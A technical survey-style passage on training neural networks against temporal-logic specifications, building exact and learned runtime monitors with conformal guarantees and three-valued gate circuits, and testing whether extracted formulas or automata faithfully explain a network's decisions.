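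Some older logical losses come with a proof that the loss is 0 if and only if the network satisfies the specification. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that this is of little use because the loss never reaches exactly 0 in practice. They instead prove that each value of their own loss corresponds to a degree of provability in a new logic. So far, the result covers only specifications without "for all" or "there exists".

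Flinkow and colleagues measured the gap between performing well in tests of a rule and provably satisfying it. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits under the rule that the correct digit must keep the highest score when the pixels change slightly. They then searched for violations with an automated attack and, on a random sample of images, ran a verifier that checks every permitted change. The STL-style loss is a smooth version of STL's robustness measure, although the digit rule has no temporal operators. Quantitative linear logic builds "and" and "or" from log-sum-exp.

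| Logic used in training | Attack found no violation | Verifier proved the rule | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Exact minimum and maximum | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| STL-style loss | 68.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Quantitative linear logic | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

With the exact minimum and maximum, the attack found no violation on almost 95 percent of images, yet the verifier found one for more than 99 percent of those it checked. The attack follows the gradient of the logical loss, so if the loss has poor gradients, both the test and training can miss violations. The exact minimum preserves the meaning of "and" but still produced no verified cases, so a correct evaluator is not enough. The 46 percent for quantitative linear logic is an average over five runs that varied widely. Flinkow and colleagues have no proven bound that links a low loss to satisfaction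 of the specification.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) ranks turning a specification into a loss as the weakest way to train a network to satisfy a property. Certified training, which builds verification methods into the loss, gives stronger guarantees but usually handles a much narrower range of specifications.

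## Can learned monitors be relied on at run time?

For many rules, engineers can use an exact monitor instead of a learned one. An exact monitor computes robustness directly from the sensor readings and needs no training data. Its verdict is correct for the readings it receives, but can be wrong about the road if a sensor is faulty. If engineers keep the monitor separate from the car's networks, a fault in a network cannot corrupt it.

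People can still overestimate how much an exact verdict covers. Yamaguchi and colleagues give the example of a rule that whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal must reach 3 within 5 time units. If the request never rises above 2, the signal satisfies the rule with robustness +1, even though nothing has tested the system's response. Their tool can therefore hold the request fixed and measure only how far the grant is from breaking the rule. Here it returns infinity, because no change to the grant could break the rule.

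The main drawback of exact monitors is delay, but they can warn earlier if engineers know how the machine moves. *Model predictive online monitoring of dynamical systems for nested signal temporal logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2026) describes a monitor that uses sets, computed in advance, of the states from which the machine can still satisfy the rest of the rule. At run time, the monitor tracks which parts of the rule are satisfied, violated or unknown, and checks whether the current state is in the corresponding set. In the earlier shield example, the car needs 2 metres to stop closing on the one ahead. At a gap of 6.5 metres it still obeys the 5-metre rule, but no action can keep the gap from falling to 4.5 metres, so the monitor reports a violation at once.

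Han and colleagues prove that their monitor gives no false alarms and misses no violation that has become inevitable. It also handles nested rules such as "eventually, always", which earlier monitors of this kind did not. However, the proof assumes exact equations of motion, and the monitor reports a violation only when no sequence of control inputs could satisfy the rule. At a gap of 8 metres, for example, it reports that the rule is still achievable even if the controller is about to accelerate.

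To give a useful warning at 8 metres in that example, a monitor would have to predict what the controller and the other driver will do, and nobody has exact equations for a human driver. A network can learn their behaviour from recordings and give a verdict before the rule's time window has closed. Networks are also hard to avoid when the monitor's input is a camera image. But a prediction can be wrong, so people need some other reason to trust a learned monitor.

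### Early monitors made of neurons

The first neural monitors computed exact verdicts rather than predictions, partly for speed and partly so that the monitor could change. *Neural-Symbolic Monitoring and Adaptation* (Perotti, d'Avila Garcez and Boella, 2015) describes RuleRunner, which compiles a formula in linear temporal logic into a network. Each operator becomes a small network that reproduces its truth table, with one hidden neuron for each cell of the table and output neurons for "true", "false" and "undecided". Connections between these small networks follow the structure of the formula.

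Suppose RuleRunner is monitoring the rule "a, or eventually b", and neither a nor b is true at the first step. The "or" is then undecided, and RuleRunner switches to a version of it that checks only "eventually b", so the network does not have to store the fact that a was false. When the trace ends, every undecided value becomes true or false.

RuleRunner can also adapt a rule when people correct its verdicts. Perotti and colleagues give the example of a security rule that requires users to log out before logging in again. In a laboratory where people use several machines, the rule raises alarms that the security manager considers harmless, so the manager relabels the traces that triggered them. For each operator, RuleRunner works backwards from the desired verdict to the value that the operator should have produced at each step, and trains only that operator's outputs. It can also add neurons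 for a fact that the original rule did not mention, such as whether the login came from the laboratory.

In one test, the monitor started with "a or b" while the labels came from "a and b", and its accuracy was 49.9 percent. Retraining the part for a raised accuracy to 76.5 percent, and retraining the part for b raised it to 73.4 percent. Retraining the "or" raised it to 100 percent by changing two entries in its truth table. In another test, "a until b" became "eventually b", again with 100 percent accuracy. Both rules are tiny, and each needed only a small change to one operator. Perotti and colleagues acknowledge that their method searches only close to the original formula. Letting labels change a safety rule is also risky, because an operator who marks inconvenient alarms as false will weaken it. The adapted monitor can at least be read as a formula, so a second person can review the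 change.

Two years later, *Neural Models For Monitoring and Control with Applications in Automotive Domain* (Selyunin, 2017) presented monitors built from spiking neurons. These neurons add up incoming pulses and send out a pulse when the total reaches a threshold. The design came from IBM's TrueNorth chip, which was not publicly available, so Selyunin ran the neurons on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. A pulse from the last neuron means the signal satisfies the rule at that step.

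Selyunin calculated the settings for each neuron instead of training them. In the neuron for "and", each input pulse adds 9, a constant leak subtracts 14, and the threshold is 4. Two pulses give 18 − 14 = 4, so the neuron fires, while one pulse gives −5. The main example was a missile launch, in which the firing signal had to follow the launch signal within four steps, with no detonation for at least the next five. The monitor needed 46 neurons and used 8.6 percent of the FPGA's look-up tables. It was as reliable as any other exact monitor and had the same delay.

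### Predicting robustness from a partial signal

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses a recurrent network to predict the rest of the signal. The monitor appends the predicted readings to the observed ones and computes the robustness of the combined signal. It then uses conformal prediction, the calibration method described earlier for learned formulas, to bound how far the computed robustness may exceed the true value.

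Suppose the car has reached second 2 with readings of 12, 9 and 6 metres, and the network predicts 6.5 and 8 metres for seconds 3 and 4. The predicted robustness is +1. Engineers have made the same kind of prediction on k recorded drives and sorted the errors by size. For an error level δ, they take the error at position

⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 drives and δ = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. If it is 0.6 metres, the true robustness is at least +0.4 with a probability of 90 percent or more, and the monitor can report satisfaction two seconds early. If it is 1.5 metres, the lower limit is −0.5 and the verdict stays open.

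Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which bounds each predicted reading instead of the final score. If the predictions are accurate to within 1 metre at second 3 and 2 metres at second 4, the gap is at least 5.5 metres and then 6 metres, so the robustness is at least +0.5. Engineers can reuse these bounds for a different rule about the same readings. Neither method requires retraining the network when the rule changes. The researchers tested both methods on simulations of an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car.

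Under the formula, a stricter guarantee requires more data. An error level of 10 percent requires at least nine calibration drives, and 0.1 percent requires at least 999. With fewer drives, the position falls beyond the end of the list, so the bound is infinite.

### What the bounds assume

The guarantee holds for any network, however poor, because a poor network gets wide bounds. But it assumes that the calibration drives and the new drive are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent drives from the same source meet this condition. A new city, a repaired sensor or a software update can break it. The monitor can also break it, because later drives differ from the recordings if its alarms make the car brake.

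One remedy is to widen the bounds in advance. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes how wider bounds keep their coverage if the new conditions differ from the old by no more than a stated amount. The monitor computes the lowest robustness within these bounds and triggers a safety override if that value is negative. Engineers must still choose how large a difference to allow for before seeing the new conditions.

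Even without any change, the guarantee is an average over all drives. If one drive in ten is in fog, the bounds could hold in 95 percent of clear drives and only 45 percent of foggy ones, and still reach 90 percent overall. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) address this in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* for cases that engineers can name. At a junction, for example, a car may turn left, turn right or go straight. A single interval covering all three might run from a clear violation to comfortable safety, which would not help the driver. Their monitor instead generates many possible futures with a diffusion model, sorts them by manoeuvre, and calibrates a separate interval for each manoeuvre.

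When the monitor used the correct definitions of the manoeuvres, the measured coverage of individual manoeuvres ranged from 86.2 to 99.7 percent, against a target of 90 percent. Five of the 16 values fell below the target, though only by a few points, which may be because the number of test states was limited. On three of the five test problems, the combined width of the separate intervals was about half that of a single interval. On another, it was 18 percent greater. On the last, a robot in a room with obstacles rarely took two of its four routes, and some intervals for those routes were infinitely wide. An infinitely wide interval always contains the true value, but it doesn't help in the rare situation that the monitor was supposed to cover.

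When a new road user appears, Cairoli and colleagues recalibrate using simulations of that road user's behaviour. The guarantee then depends on how well the simulations match real pedestrians and drivers.

A further weakness is that good coverage can hide missed violations. Hoxha and colleagues, whose camera-based monitor reports on the recent past, tested two strengths of guarantee on 567 real driving scenarios from Waymo, each 8.8 seconds long. The weaker one applies to a randomly chosen moment in a scenario, and the stronger one to all moments together. Both used a 90 percent level. The table covers three rules, each requiring a different condition to have held throughout the last few readings:

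| Moments when the rule really held | Certified safe, weaker guarantee | Violations certified safe, weaker guarantee | Certified safe, stronger guarantee | Violations certified safe, stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% | 0% |
| 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 0% |
| 40% | 21.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 0% |

Under the weaker guarantee, the monitor's bounds held more than 90 percent of the time, but it certified almost a third of the violations of the first rule as safe. Out of 1,000 moments, about 40 broke that rule, and the monitor certified about 13 of them. It could have certified all 40 and still met the guarantee, because it would have been wrong 4 percent of the time and the guarantee permits 10 percent. When violations are rarer than the permitted error level, coverage doesn't indicate how many of them the monitor catches.

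With the stronger guarantee, the monitor issued no false certificates in this test, but for the second rule it certified only 4.3 percent of moments as safe, although 62 percent were safe. A car that slowed down whenever it lacked a certificate would hardly ever drive normally.

### A monitor built from three-valued gates

Conformal bounds describe how often a monitor errs, but not how it behaves when a sensor fails. An ordinary recurrent network stores its memory as continuous numbers that don't distinguish "false" from "unknown", and losing one input can change its verdict from "violated" to "satisfied". *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that computes with three values: −1 for false, 0 for unknown and +1 for true.

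The logic, which goes back to the mathematician Stephen Kleene, computes "and", "or" and "not" in the same way as robustness. "False and unknown" is therefore false, since it would be false whatever the missing value was, while "true and unknown" is unknown.

At each step, the monitor takes in the current predicates and a list of stored values. It passes them through several layers of two-input gates and outputs a verdict and a new list of stored values. The stored values all start at 0. Each gate input and output takes one of three values, so a gate has nine input combinations and there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible gates.

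Training cannot adjust a choice among 19,683 gates gradually. Each gate is therefore a polynomial with nine adjustable coefficients, and for every truth table exactly one such polynomial gives the right value in all nine cases. The one for "and" is

(a + b − a² − b² + ab + a²b²) / 2

The polynomial gives 0 when a = 1 and b = 0, and −1 when a = −1, whatever the value of b, even a fraction such as 0.3. It changes smoothly between the exact values, so a gradient can pass through it. A penalty added during training slowly pushes each polynomial towards an exact truth table.

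The next step is hardening. Rounding each polynomial separately works poorly here because the circuit feeds its output back into itself, and a small error in one gate affects every later step. Damera and colleagues instead use what they call trajectory distillation:

1. They run the trained network on recorded trajectories and note its verdicts.
2. They round every polynomial to the nearest gate to get a first circuit.
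3. Working from the output back to the input, they try each permitted gate in each position and keep the one that makes the circuit disagree least with the noted verdicts.
4. They repeat this until nothing improves, which takes three to seven passes.

The finished circuit uses no fractions and could run on a simple chip. It imitates the network's verdicts, whether or not those were correct.

### Why losing an input cannot reverse a verdict

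The guarantee depends on which gates are permitted. Damera and colleagues define two types of gate, based on two ways of ordering the three values. The numerical order is −1, 0, +1, and a gate is numerically monotone if raising an input never lowers its output. This property keeps the stored values stable from step to step, and 175 gates have it.

The information order places 0 (unknown) below both −1 (false) and +1 (true), and does not rank −1 against +1 because they are equally definite. A gate is information-monotone if making an input less definite can only leave the output unchanged or make it unknown. There are 197 such gates, including "and", "or" and "not".

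Information monotonicity prevents a gate's output from switching from "false" to "true" when a sensor fails, but numerical monotonicity does not. For example, a gate that outputs "true" when its first input is true or unknown, and "false" when that input is false, is numerically monotone. If the sensor supplying that input reports "false" and then fails, the input becomes unknown and the output switches to "true".

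The proof goes through the circuit layer by layer. If every gate is information-monotone and one predicate changes from a definite value to unknown, each gate in the first layer either keeps its output or switches to 0. The inputs to the next layer are then the same or less definite, so the same reasoning applies to each layer up to the verdict. The verdict can therefore change from "violated" to "unknown" but never to "satisfied". Damera and colleagues state the result for a single step with fixed stored values, but the argument also extends from one step to the next because the gates process stored values like any other input.

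They also prove that if all inputs and stored values are unknown, the output is unknown too, provided that no gate is constant.

Neither result guarantees that the original verdict is correct. A monitor that wrongly reports "satisfied" when it has all its inputs may still do so when some are missing. The proof also covers only inputs marked as unknown. If a camera freezes and keeps showing a clear road, its output is not marked as unknown, so the monitor will use it.

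Only 20 gates are both numerically monotone and information-monotone, and three of those are constant. The 20 include "and" and "or", and Damera and colleagues show that the memory for "always", "eventually" and "until" needs no other gates. But restricting the search to the 20 gates lowered accuracy too much, so they first harden the network with numerically monotone gates, then swap in gates from the 20 wherever this lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. In the finished circuits, 76 to 86 percent of gates were among the 20. The proof requires every gate to be information-monotone, so it does not apply to any of these circuits as a whole.

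### The maze test

Damera and colleagues tested the monitor on 816 trajectories of 20 steps each, in which a simulated object moves through a maze. Five predicates describe whether the object is safe, moving, at the goal, heading for the goal and getting closer to it, and six formulas combine these predicates. One formula requires that, at the current step and each of the next three, the object heads for the goal until it arrives, which must happen within three steps.

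The two trained versions of the network differ in how the correct answers for training are computed. The late-rounding version computes robustness from the full measurements and then rounds the result to −1, 0 or +1. The early-rounding version rounds each predicate first and evaluates the formula on the rounded values. Early rounding can turn a definite answer into "unknown", but it provably never turns "satisfied" into "violated" or the reverse. It trains the network to give only verdicts that its inputs can support.

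The table gives averages over the six formulas. The exact method is STLCG++ applied only to the readings so far.

| | Exact evaluation of readings so far | Plain recurrent network | Late rounding | Early rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts correct | 38.2% | 71.4% | 69.8% | 64.0% |
| Verdicts not reversed when one input is missing | not tested | 91.3% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| Consistent over all combinations of missing inputs | not tested | does not apply | 85.4% | 93.0% |

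All three learned monitors were far more accurate than exact evaluation of an incomplete signal. But an exact monitor can wait for the window to close, which takes five or six steps for these formulas, and then give the right verdict. The learned monitors avoid that wait but are wrong about three times in ten. That error rate may be acceptable for an early warning that makes a robot slow down while an exact monitor running alongside gives the final verdict, but it is not acceptable for certifying that the robot is safe.

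The late-rounding version did at least as well as the plain recurrent network on four of the six formulas. Most of the early-rounding version's loss in accuracy came from hardening, the step that turns the polynomials into gates. On the formula described above, its accuracy fell from 77.9 percent to 55.4 percent in that step.

When one input was missing, the late-rounding version reversed verdicts almost exactly as often as the plain network, so its three-valued design brought no measurable benefit there. The early-rounding version reversed fewer verdicts, and none on three of the six formulas. The last row of the table reports a harder test, which removes inputs in every possible combination and checks whether the monitor with less information either gives the same verdict as the one with more or outputs "unknown". A fully information-monotone circuit would score 100 percent, as the early-rounding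 version did on two formulas.

The two versions also differed on the sixth formula when every input was missing. The early-rounding circuit always returned "unknown", which is correct. The late-rounding circuit and the plain network never did, probably because late rounding produces few "unknown" results to learn from.

Engineers can also train an ordinary recurrent network on data with inputs removed at random, which may make it more tolerant of missing sensors. Damera and colleagues point out that this tolerance would depend on the learned weights, whereas their property comes from the gates. Their argument is sound for a circuit that contains only information-monotone gates. For circuits in which up to a quarter of the gates are of the wrong type, the two approaches would have to be compared by experiment, and the maze test does not include that comparison.

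### How much memory a monitor needs

Damera and colleagues also offer a rule for choosing the number of stored values, which engineers otherwise find by trial and error. They state that a monitor of this kind needs at least w stored values for each "always" or "eventually" whose window spans w steps, and at least 2w for each "until". Adding these up gives the minimum for the whole formula, so the six maze formulas got between 11 and 15 stored values.

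The proof sketch assumes that the monitor must store the result for every step in the window, but this seems unnecessary for "always". If two histories had their last violation at the same moment, the monitor will give the same verdicts from then on, whatever happened earlier. It therefore only has to count the steps since the last violation. For a window of 100 steps, the count can stop at 100, which makes 101 possible values. Five stored values with three settings each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so five are enough where the stated minimum is 100. If readings can be unknown, a second counter for the steps since the last unknown reading brings the total to ten stored values.

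In Selyunin's spiking monitors, the neuron for "always in the last a steps" adds 1 for each satisfied step and resets at a violation, so the circuit needs only two neurons however long the window is. Delaying a signal by a steps takes 2a neurons, because the circuit must store every value.

Some circuits cannot count compactly, though. In a circuit made only of numerically monotone gates, changing a past reading from false to true can never lower a stored value. Such a circuit might have to distinguish 100 histories of equal length that end with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 satisfied steps, with only violations before them. Each history differs from the previous one by a single reading changed from false to true, so no stored value can fall along the series. Each value can rise at most twice, from −1 to 0 and from 0 to +1, so S values can pass through at most 2S + 1 different states. The circuit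 therefore needs at least 50 stored values to tell the 100 histories apart.

The stable gates used in hardening, not the monitoring task, therefore make memory grow linearly with the window length, at about half the stated rate. The difference hardly matters for the maze formulas, whose windows are at most four steps long. For the circuit requirement in the first section, F[0,600] G[0,300](|x| < 1), sampled once per time unit, the stated minimum is 902 stored values, while two counters need 12.

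## Does the formula explain what the network did?

When a learned monitor stops a robot, engineers want to know why. A formula is an attractive explanation because people can read and check it, but it can fit the recordings without correctly describing the network. Suppose a network sorts recorded drives into safe and unsafe, and a researcher offers "always in [0,4], distance at least 5" as the explanation. This could mean that the formula fits the data, holding on the drives that people labelled safe and failing on the rest. It could also mean that the formula matches the network's outputs, including the wrong ones, or that the network classifies drives by comparing distances with 5 metres.

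Only the claims about outputs and about the computation concern faithfulness, which is how well an explanation describes what the network computed. Suppose the formula and the network each match the labels on 95 percent of drives. If they make mistakes on different drives, they disagree with each other on 10 percent of drives. The formula is then wrong about the network's output on every drive the network misjudged, and those are the drives engineers most need to understand.

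Matching outputs does not show how the network works either. If the lead car's brake lights came on in every recording exactly when the gap fell below 5 metres, a network that used only the lights would match the formula on every recorded drive, but its output would differ from the formula's when the gap fell below 5 metres behind a car with broken brake lights.

### When the network is the formula

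The claim that the formula explains the network is easiest to support for a hardened formula network such as TLINet. In NN-TLI, its predecessor, Li and colleagues count a signal as satisfying the formula when its robustness is above zero, and the sign of the robustness decides the class. The formula is then a written form of the classifier, so it both matches the outputs and describes the computation, provided that every gate has reached 0 or 1 and the smoothing doesn't change the sign.

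The argument fails when the printed formula leaves something out. The bearing-fault network described earlier also uses importance weights that its formulas omit, so an engineer cannot recompute its scores from the text. Hardening can also separate the formula from the trained network. In the maze test, hardening one trained monitor into three-valued gates made it much less accurate. The gates describe the finished circuit exactly but the trained network poorly. This mismatch does no harm if engineers install the circuit instead of the network.

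### Extracting an automaton from a trained network

Most networks have no formula inside them, so researchers have to extract one afterwards. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L*, an older algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. In a membership query, the algorithm submits a single sequence, and the network's output on that sequence is the answer. In an equivalence query, it submits a complete candidate automaton and receives a sequence on which the candidate and the network differ, if there is one.

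Nobody can answer equivalence queries exactly for a large network, so Weiss and colleagues approximate:

1. They divide the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers it carries from step to step, into regions. At the start there is only one region.
2. Treating each region as a state gives a second, rough automaton, which they compare with the candidate.
3. When the two disagree on a sequence, they run the network on it.
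4. If the candidate was wrong, L* gets the sequence as a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions and compare again.

Every counterexample is therefore a real mistake, and every state in the final automaton corresponds to something the network does on an actual input. The process ends when the two automata agree, but both could still differ from the network, and Weiss and colleagues say they have no guarantee of equivalence. For some networks the automaton grew past 30,000 states, so they also set limits on time and size.

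Their most useful result was that some networks had reached 100 percent accuracy on both training and test data without learning the intended rule. The extraction produced short sequences that these networks misclassified. A formula fitted to the data would have hidden this failure, because the intended rule also fitted the data perfectly.

### Extracting a formula, with a statistical guarantee

An automaton with dozens of states is hard to read, so Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, extract LTL formulas instead. Their system, LEXR, also lets the user limit the explanation to certain sequences. Given the query "eventually b", for example, it looks for a formula that describes which sequences containing a b the network accepts.

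LEXR alternates between two programs. One searches for the smallest LTL formula consistent with the examples so far. The other draws random sequences and compares the formula's verdicts with the network's. Any disagreement becomes a new example, and the process stops when a whole batch passes. In round i the batch has

r = ⌈(1/ε)(i · ln 2 − ln δ)⌉

sequences, where ε is the tolerated rate of disagreement and δ the tolerated risk that the final formula exceeds it. With both at 5 percent, LEXR draws 74 sequences in round 1, 88 in round 2 and 199 in round 10.

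The batches grow because each round gives a bad formula another chance to pass by luck. A formula that disagrees with the network on at least a fraction ε of sequences has at most a (1 − ε)ʳ chance of passing r random tests. The batch size keeps this chance below δ/2 in round 1, δ/4 in round 2 and so on, and these risks add up to less than δ. So if LEXR stops by itself, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the formula and the network disagree on fewer than 5 percent of sequences.

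Few explanation methods offer such a guarantee about the network's outputs. But like the earlier conformal bounds, it covers only sequences drawn in the same way as the tests, and it can hide errors on rare events such as emergency stops. A smaller ε helps, but an ε of 0.1 percent requires 3,689 sequences in the first batch alone. LEXR also uses only the network's verdicts, so it cannot distinguish a network that measures the gap from one that relies on the brake lights.

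Ghosh and Neider allowed 400 seconds per query and repeated each run 250 times. For a network trained to accept sequences containing an a, LEXR answered the query "eventually b" with the correct formula, "eventually a and eventually b", every time. A method that extracts automata returned automata with 27 states on average for the same query. LEXR did much worse on a network trained to accept any a directly followed by b. For the query "eventually c", it ran out of time and returned formulas with an average accuracy of 56.9 percent, while the extracted automata had about 44 states and were 99 percent accurate. On a network that checks whether parentheses balance, LEXR answered nine of twelve queries perfectly and timed out on the other three.

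LTL may be unable to express what a network does within a query, in which case LEXR never finishes. But a surprising formula can also be correct. Ghosh and Neider trained a network on the rule "every a is immediately followed by b", and it made no mistakes on the test set. LEXR returned a different, longer formula because the network accepted a sequence in which an a is followed by c. The intended rule fit the test data but did not accurately describe the network.

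Both methods assume a short list of possible inputs, but sensors produce real numbers. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, let each transition of the automaton cover an interval. They record the network's inputs, hidden states and outputs, arrange the recordings as a tree, and merge points that have the same output and similar hidden states. On seven simple rules, such as "never three negative numbers in a row", the automata had one to four states and matched the network on every test. Engineers must choose in advance which numbers to group together. If the grouping is too coarse, recordings whose inputs fall into the same groups may have different outputs, and this conflict reveals the problem.

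Using a network's hidden states gives some evidence about its computation as well as its outputs. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) builds its automaton entirely from hidden states, treating each distinct list of hidden values as a state. If two input sequences leave a recurrent network with exactly the same hidden values, it will process any later input the same way after either sequence, so both belong to one state.

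### How STELLE decides and explains

Instead of extracting formulas afterwards, researchers can make formulas the network's input. A model of this kind, called a concept model, scores each signal against a list of formulas and passes the scores to further layers. STELLE, which Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Guided by Stars*, is the most developed example for STL. It reaches a decision as follows:

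1. **List of formulas.** Before training, software generates at least 1,000 short STL formulas, each with at most five symbols and one measurement. It drops formulas that behave almost exactly like one already on the list.
2. **Formula scores.** An extension of the STL kernel places the signal in the same space as the formulas and gives it a score for each one.
3. **Class comparison.** For each formula and class, STELLE takes the signal's robustness, subtracts the average for the competing signals, ignores the sign, and divides by their standard deviation. A large result means that the signal is unusual for the other classes.
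4. **Classifier.** STELLE multiplies the formula scores by the class comparisons and passes the products, squeezed to between −1 and 1, to an ordinary neural network, which chooses the class.

The formulas keep their meaning, but some of it does not reach the classifier. Suppose unsafe drives have an average robustness of −2 on the car's rule, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Drives that score +1 and −5 are both two standard deviations from that average, so the class comparison treats a safe drive and an exceptionally dangerous one alike.

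The formula scores do not fully make up for this, because by the published definition they do not measure how well the signal satisfies each formula, as Ferfoglia and colleagues say they do. The kernel averages each formula's robustness over random signals, weighted by their squared distance from the actual signal, so the most distant signals count most. For example, each signal might be a single reading x, with the formula x ≥ 0 and random signals at −2, 0 and 2. A signal at 1 then satisfies the formula but scores (9 × (−2) + 1 × 0 + 1 × 2)/3 = −5.3, while a signal at −1 violates it and scores +5.3. The classifier can learn to allow for the reversed sign, but a reader who takes a high score to mean "strongly satisfied" would be misled, unless the software departs from the published definition.

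STELLE explains a decision by tracing it back through the classifier with integrated gradients. This method gradually moves all the products from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one changes the output along the way. Suppose a classifier multiplies two inputs, 2 and 3, to get 6. The ordinary gradients are 3 and 2, whereas integrated gradients assign 3 to each input, for a total of 6, the whole output.

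The method's credits measure how strongly the output depends on each formula, but not how the classifier combines the formulas. One claimed advantage of the method is that any two networks with the same outputs get the same credits, but this means the credits cannot show which of two different computations took place. The credits also depend on the starting point. In STELLE, zero means that the signal is average in some respect, not that the formula is absent.

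Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025) had published a simpler design a few months earlier, in *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics*. A single linear layer determined the class, so each product's contribution was its value times a weight. The class comparison kept its sign, and the kernel gave nearby signals more weight than distant ones. That version was easier to explain faithfully, but the paper reports no measured results, so how much accuracy the later design's added layers gained is unknown.

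### From the classifier's formulas to the printed explanation

STELLE keeps the formulas whose credit differs most between the chosen class and the others, until they account for 80 percent of the total. It then edits each one. Suppose a formula is "always in [0,4], distance at least 3". The drive being explained never gets closer than 6 metres, so its robustness is +3. The most similar drive of another class gets as close as 4 metres, so its robustness is +1. STELLE raises the threshold by the midpoint, 2, and the formula becomes "always in [0,4], distance at least 5". If an edited formula does not hold for the drive being explained, STELLE negates it. Finally, it simplifies the edited formulas and joins them with "and".

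The new threshold of 5 metres separates the drives neatly, but the network never used it. The formula the engineer reads has the same structure as the one the classifier used, but its number comes from the training data. Keeping the original threshold alongside the edited one would be easy and would show how much they differ.

### What STELLE's results measure

Ferfoglia and colleagues tested STELLE on ten public data sets of movements, heart and brain signals, and chemical spectra. Its mean accuracy, which they call competitive, was 0.64, while most of the methods they compared it with averaged between 0.68 and 0.79. It came close to the others on some movement data, scoring 0.94 on a set that includes simulated epileptic seizures, where the others averaged 0.97. On brain recordings of hand movements it scored 0.27, barely better than guessing among four classes, but the others averaged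 only 0.37. On spectra of alcohol solutions it scored 0.32, while the best alternative scored 0.82.

The main measure for explanations of single decisions is local separability, the percentage of training signals from other classes for which the formula gives a different result than it does for the signal being explained. Ferfoglia and colleagues measured it on three data sets, and every explanation scored 100 percent. But STELLE had just tuned the thresholds to separate those signals, and the settings for this experiment prioritized separation over brevity.

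A formula can also get a perfect local separability score without being informative. "The distance at second 2 is between 5.99 and 6.01 metres" might hold for only one drive, and it would then separate that drive from every other class. The score does not measure whether the formula holds for similar drives, and it does not use the network's outputs.

For each misclassified signal, Ferfoglia and colleagues produced one explanation for the class the network chose and another for the correct class. Both kinds scored 100 percent. Because explanations for and against the network's decision received the same perfect score, the score cannot establish why the network made that decision.

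Explanations of mistakes tended to be longer. On a set of basic movements, explanations averaged 9 nodes (symbols in the formula) for correct decisions and 19 for wrong ones. Ferfoglia and colleagues suggest that the network needs more elaborate conditions when its prediction is less certain. Unusual signals may also be harder to separate with simple formulas. In the seizure data the averages were much closer, at 9.2 and 9.7 nodes, so length is not yet a dependable warning sign.

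STELLE also produces a global formula for each class. It collects the local explanations of all training signals with that true label, selects a small set that covers most of them, and joins the set with "or". Ferfoglia and colleagues use true labels instead of the network's decisions so that the formulas reflect the nature of the class and not the biases of one model, and so that they can update the formulas with new data without retraining. These aims are sensible for someone who wants to learn about seizures, but an engineer deciding whether to trust the network needs to see the biases that this choice removes. The network still has some influence, because its credits determine which formulas are available.

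| Data set | Network accuracy | Global separability | Recall | Specificity | Average nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicMotions | 0.96 | 60.6% | 50.0% | 97.5% | 30.2 |
| ERing (hand gestures) | 0.84 | 71.4% | 66.7% | 98.7% | 8.7 |
| Epilepsy | 0.94 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 93.9% | 101.8 |

A formula's recall is the share of signals in its class that satisfy it, and its specificity is the share of other signals that do not. On BasicMotions, the network classifies 96 percent of signals correctly, but only half of all signals satisfy the formula for their class. The formulas therefore do not explain the network's output for at least 46 percent of signals, which it classifies correctly even though they do not satisfy the formula for their class.

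The separability figures are hard to interpret. Ferfoglia and colleagues define separability as the share of all signals, inside and outside a class, that the class's formula sorts correctly. With four equal classes, a formula that is never true would score 75 percent. The recall and specificity for BasicMotions imply a separability of about 86 percent, but the reported figure is 60.6. For Epilepsy, the overall figure of 71.8 percent is lower than both the figure for correctly classified signals (72.2) and the figure for misclassified ones (95.9), which is impossible for an average of the two. Ferfoglia and colleagues probably calculated something other than what they defined.

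A formula of 102 nodes is also not much of an explanation, as the paper partly acknowledges in its list of limitations. Even short formulas need careful reading. The published formula for one ERing class has three alternatives, which the paper presents as three distinct patterns. One is that measurement x₁ reaches 1.84 between steps 12 and 19. Another requires the same thing plus a condition on x₂, so it holds only when the first does and adds nothing to the formula.

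### Testing an explanation against the network

The obvious improvement is to measure how often the formula and the network classify new signals the same way. *L2GTX* (2026) does this for class-level explanations made of patterns such as rising trends and local peaks, scoring them by faithfulness to the classifier. STELLE's formulas could be tested the same way without new theory. The agreement rate needs a baseline, though, because a formula that is always true will usually agree with a network that classifies most signals as normal. Measuring agreement separately on signals the network misclassifies would be a harder test.

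Changing the signal gives a test that is closer to the network's computation. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey, defines a counterfactual as an altered input that stays as close as possible to the original but gets a different output from the network. Altered inputs can also test a formula. In the drive with gaps of 12, 9, 6, 4 and 7 metres, raising the 4 to 5 makes the drive satisfy the rule. If the network still outputs "unsafe", the rule does not explain its output. A second test restores the gap to 4 metres and switches off the lead car's brake lights. If the output changes to "safe", the network was relying on something that the formula does not mention. Ordinary recordings could not reveal this, because the lights and the gap always changed together.

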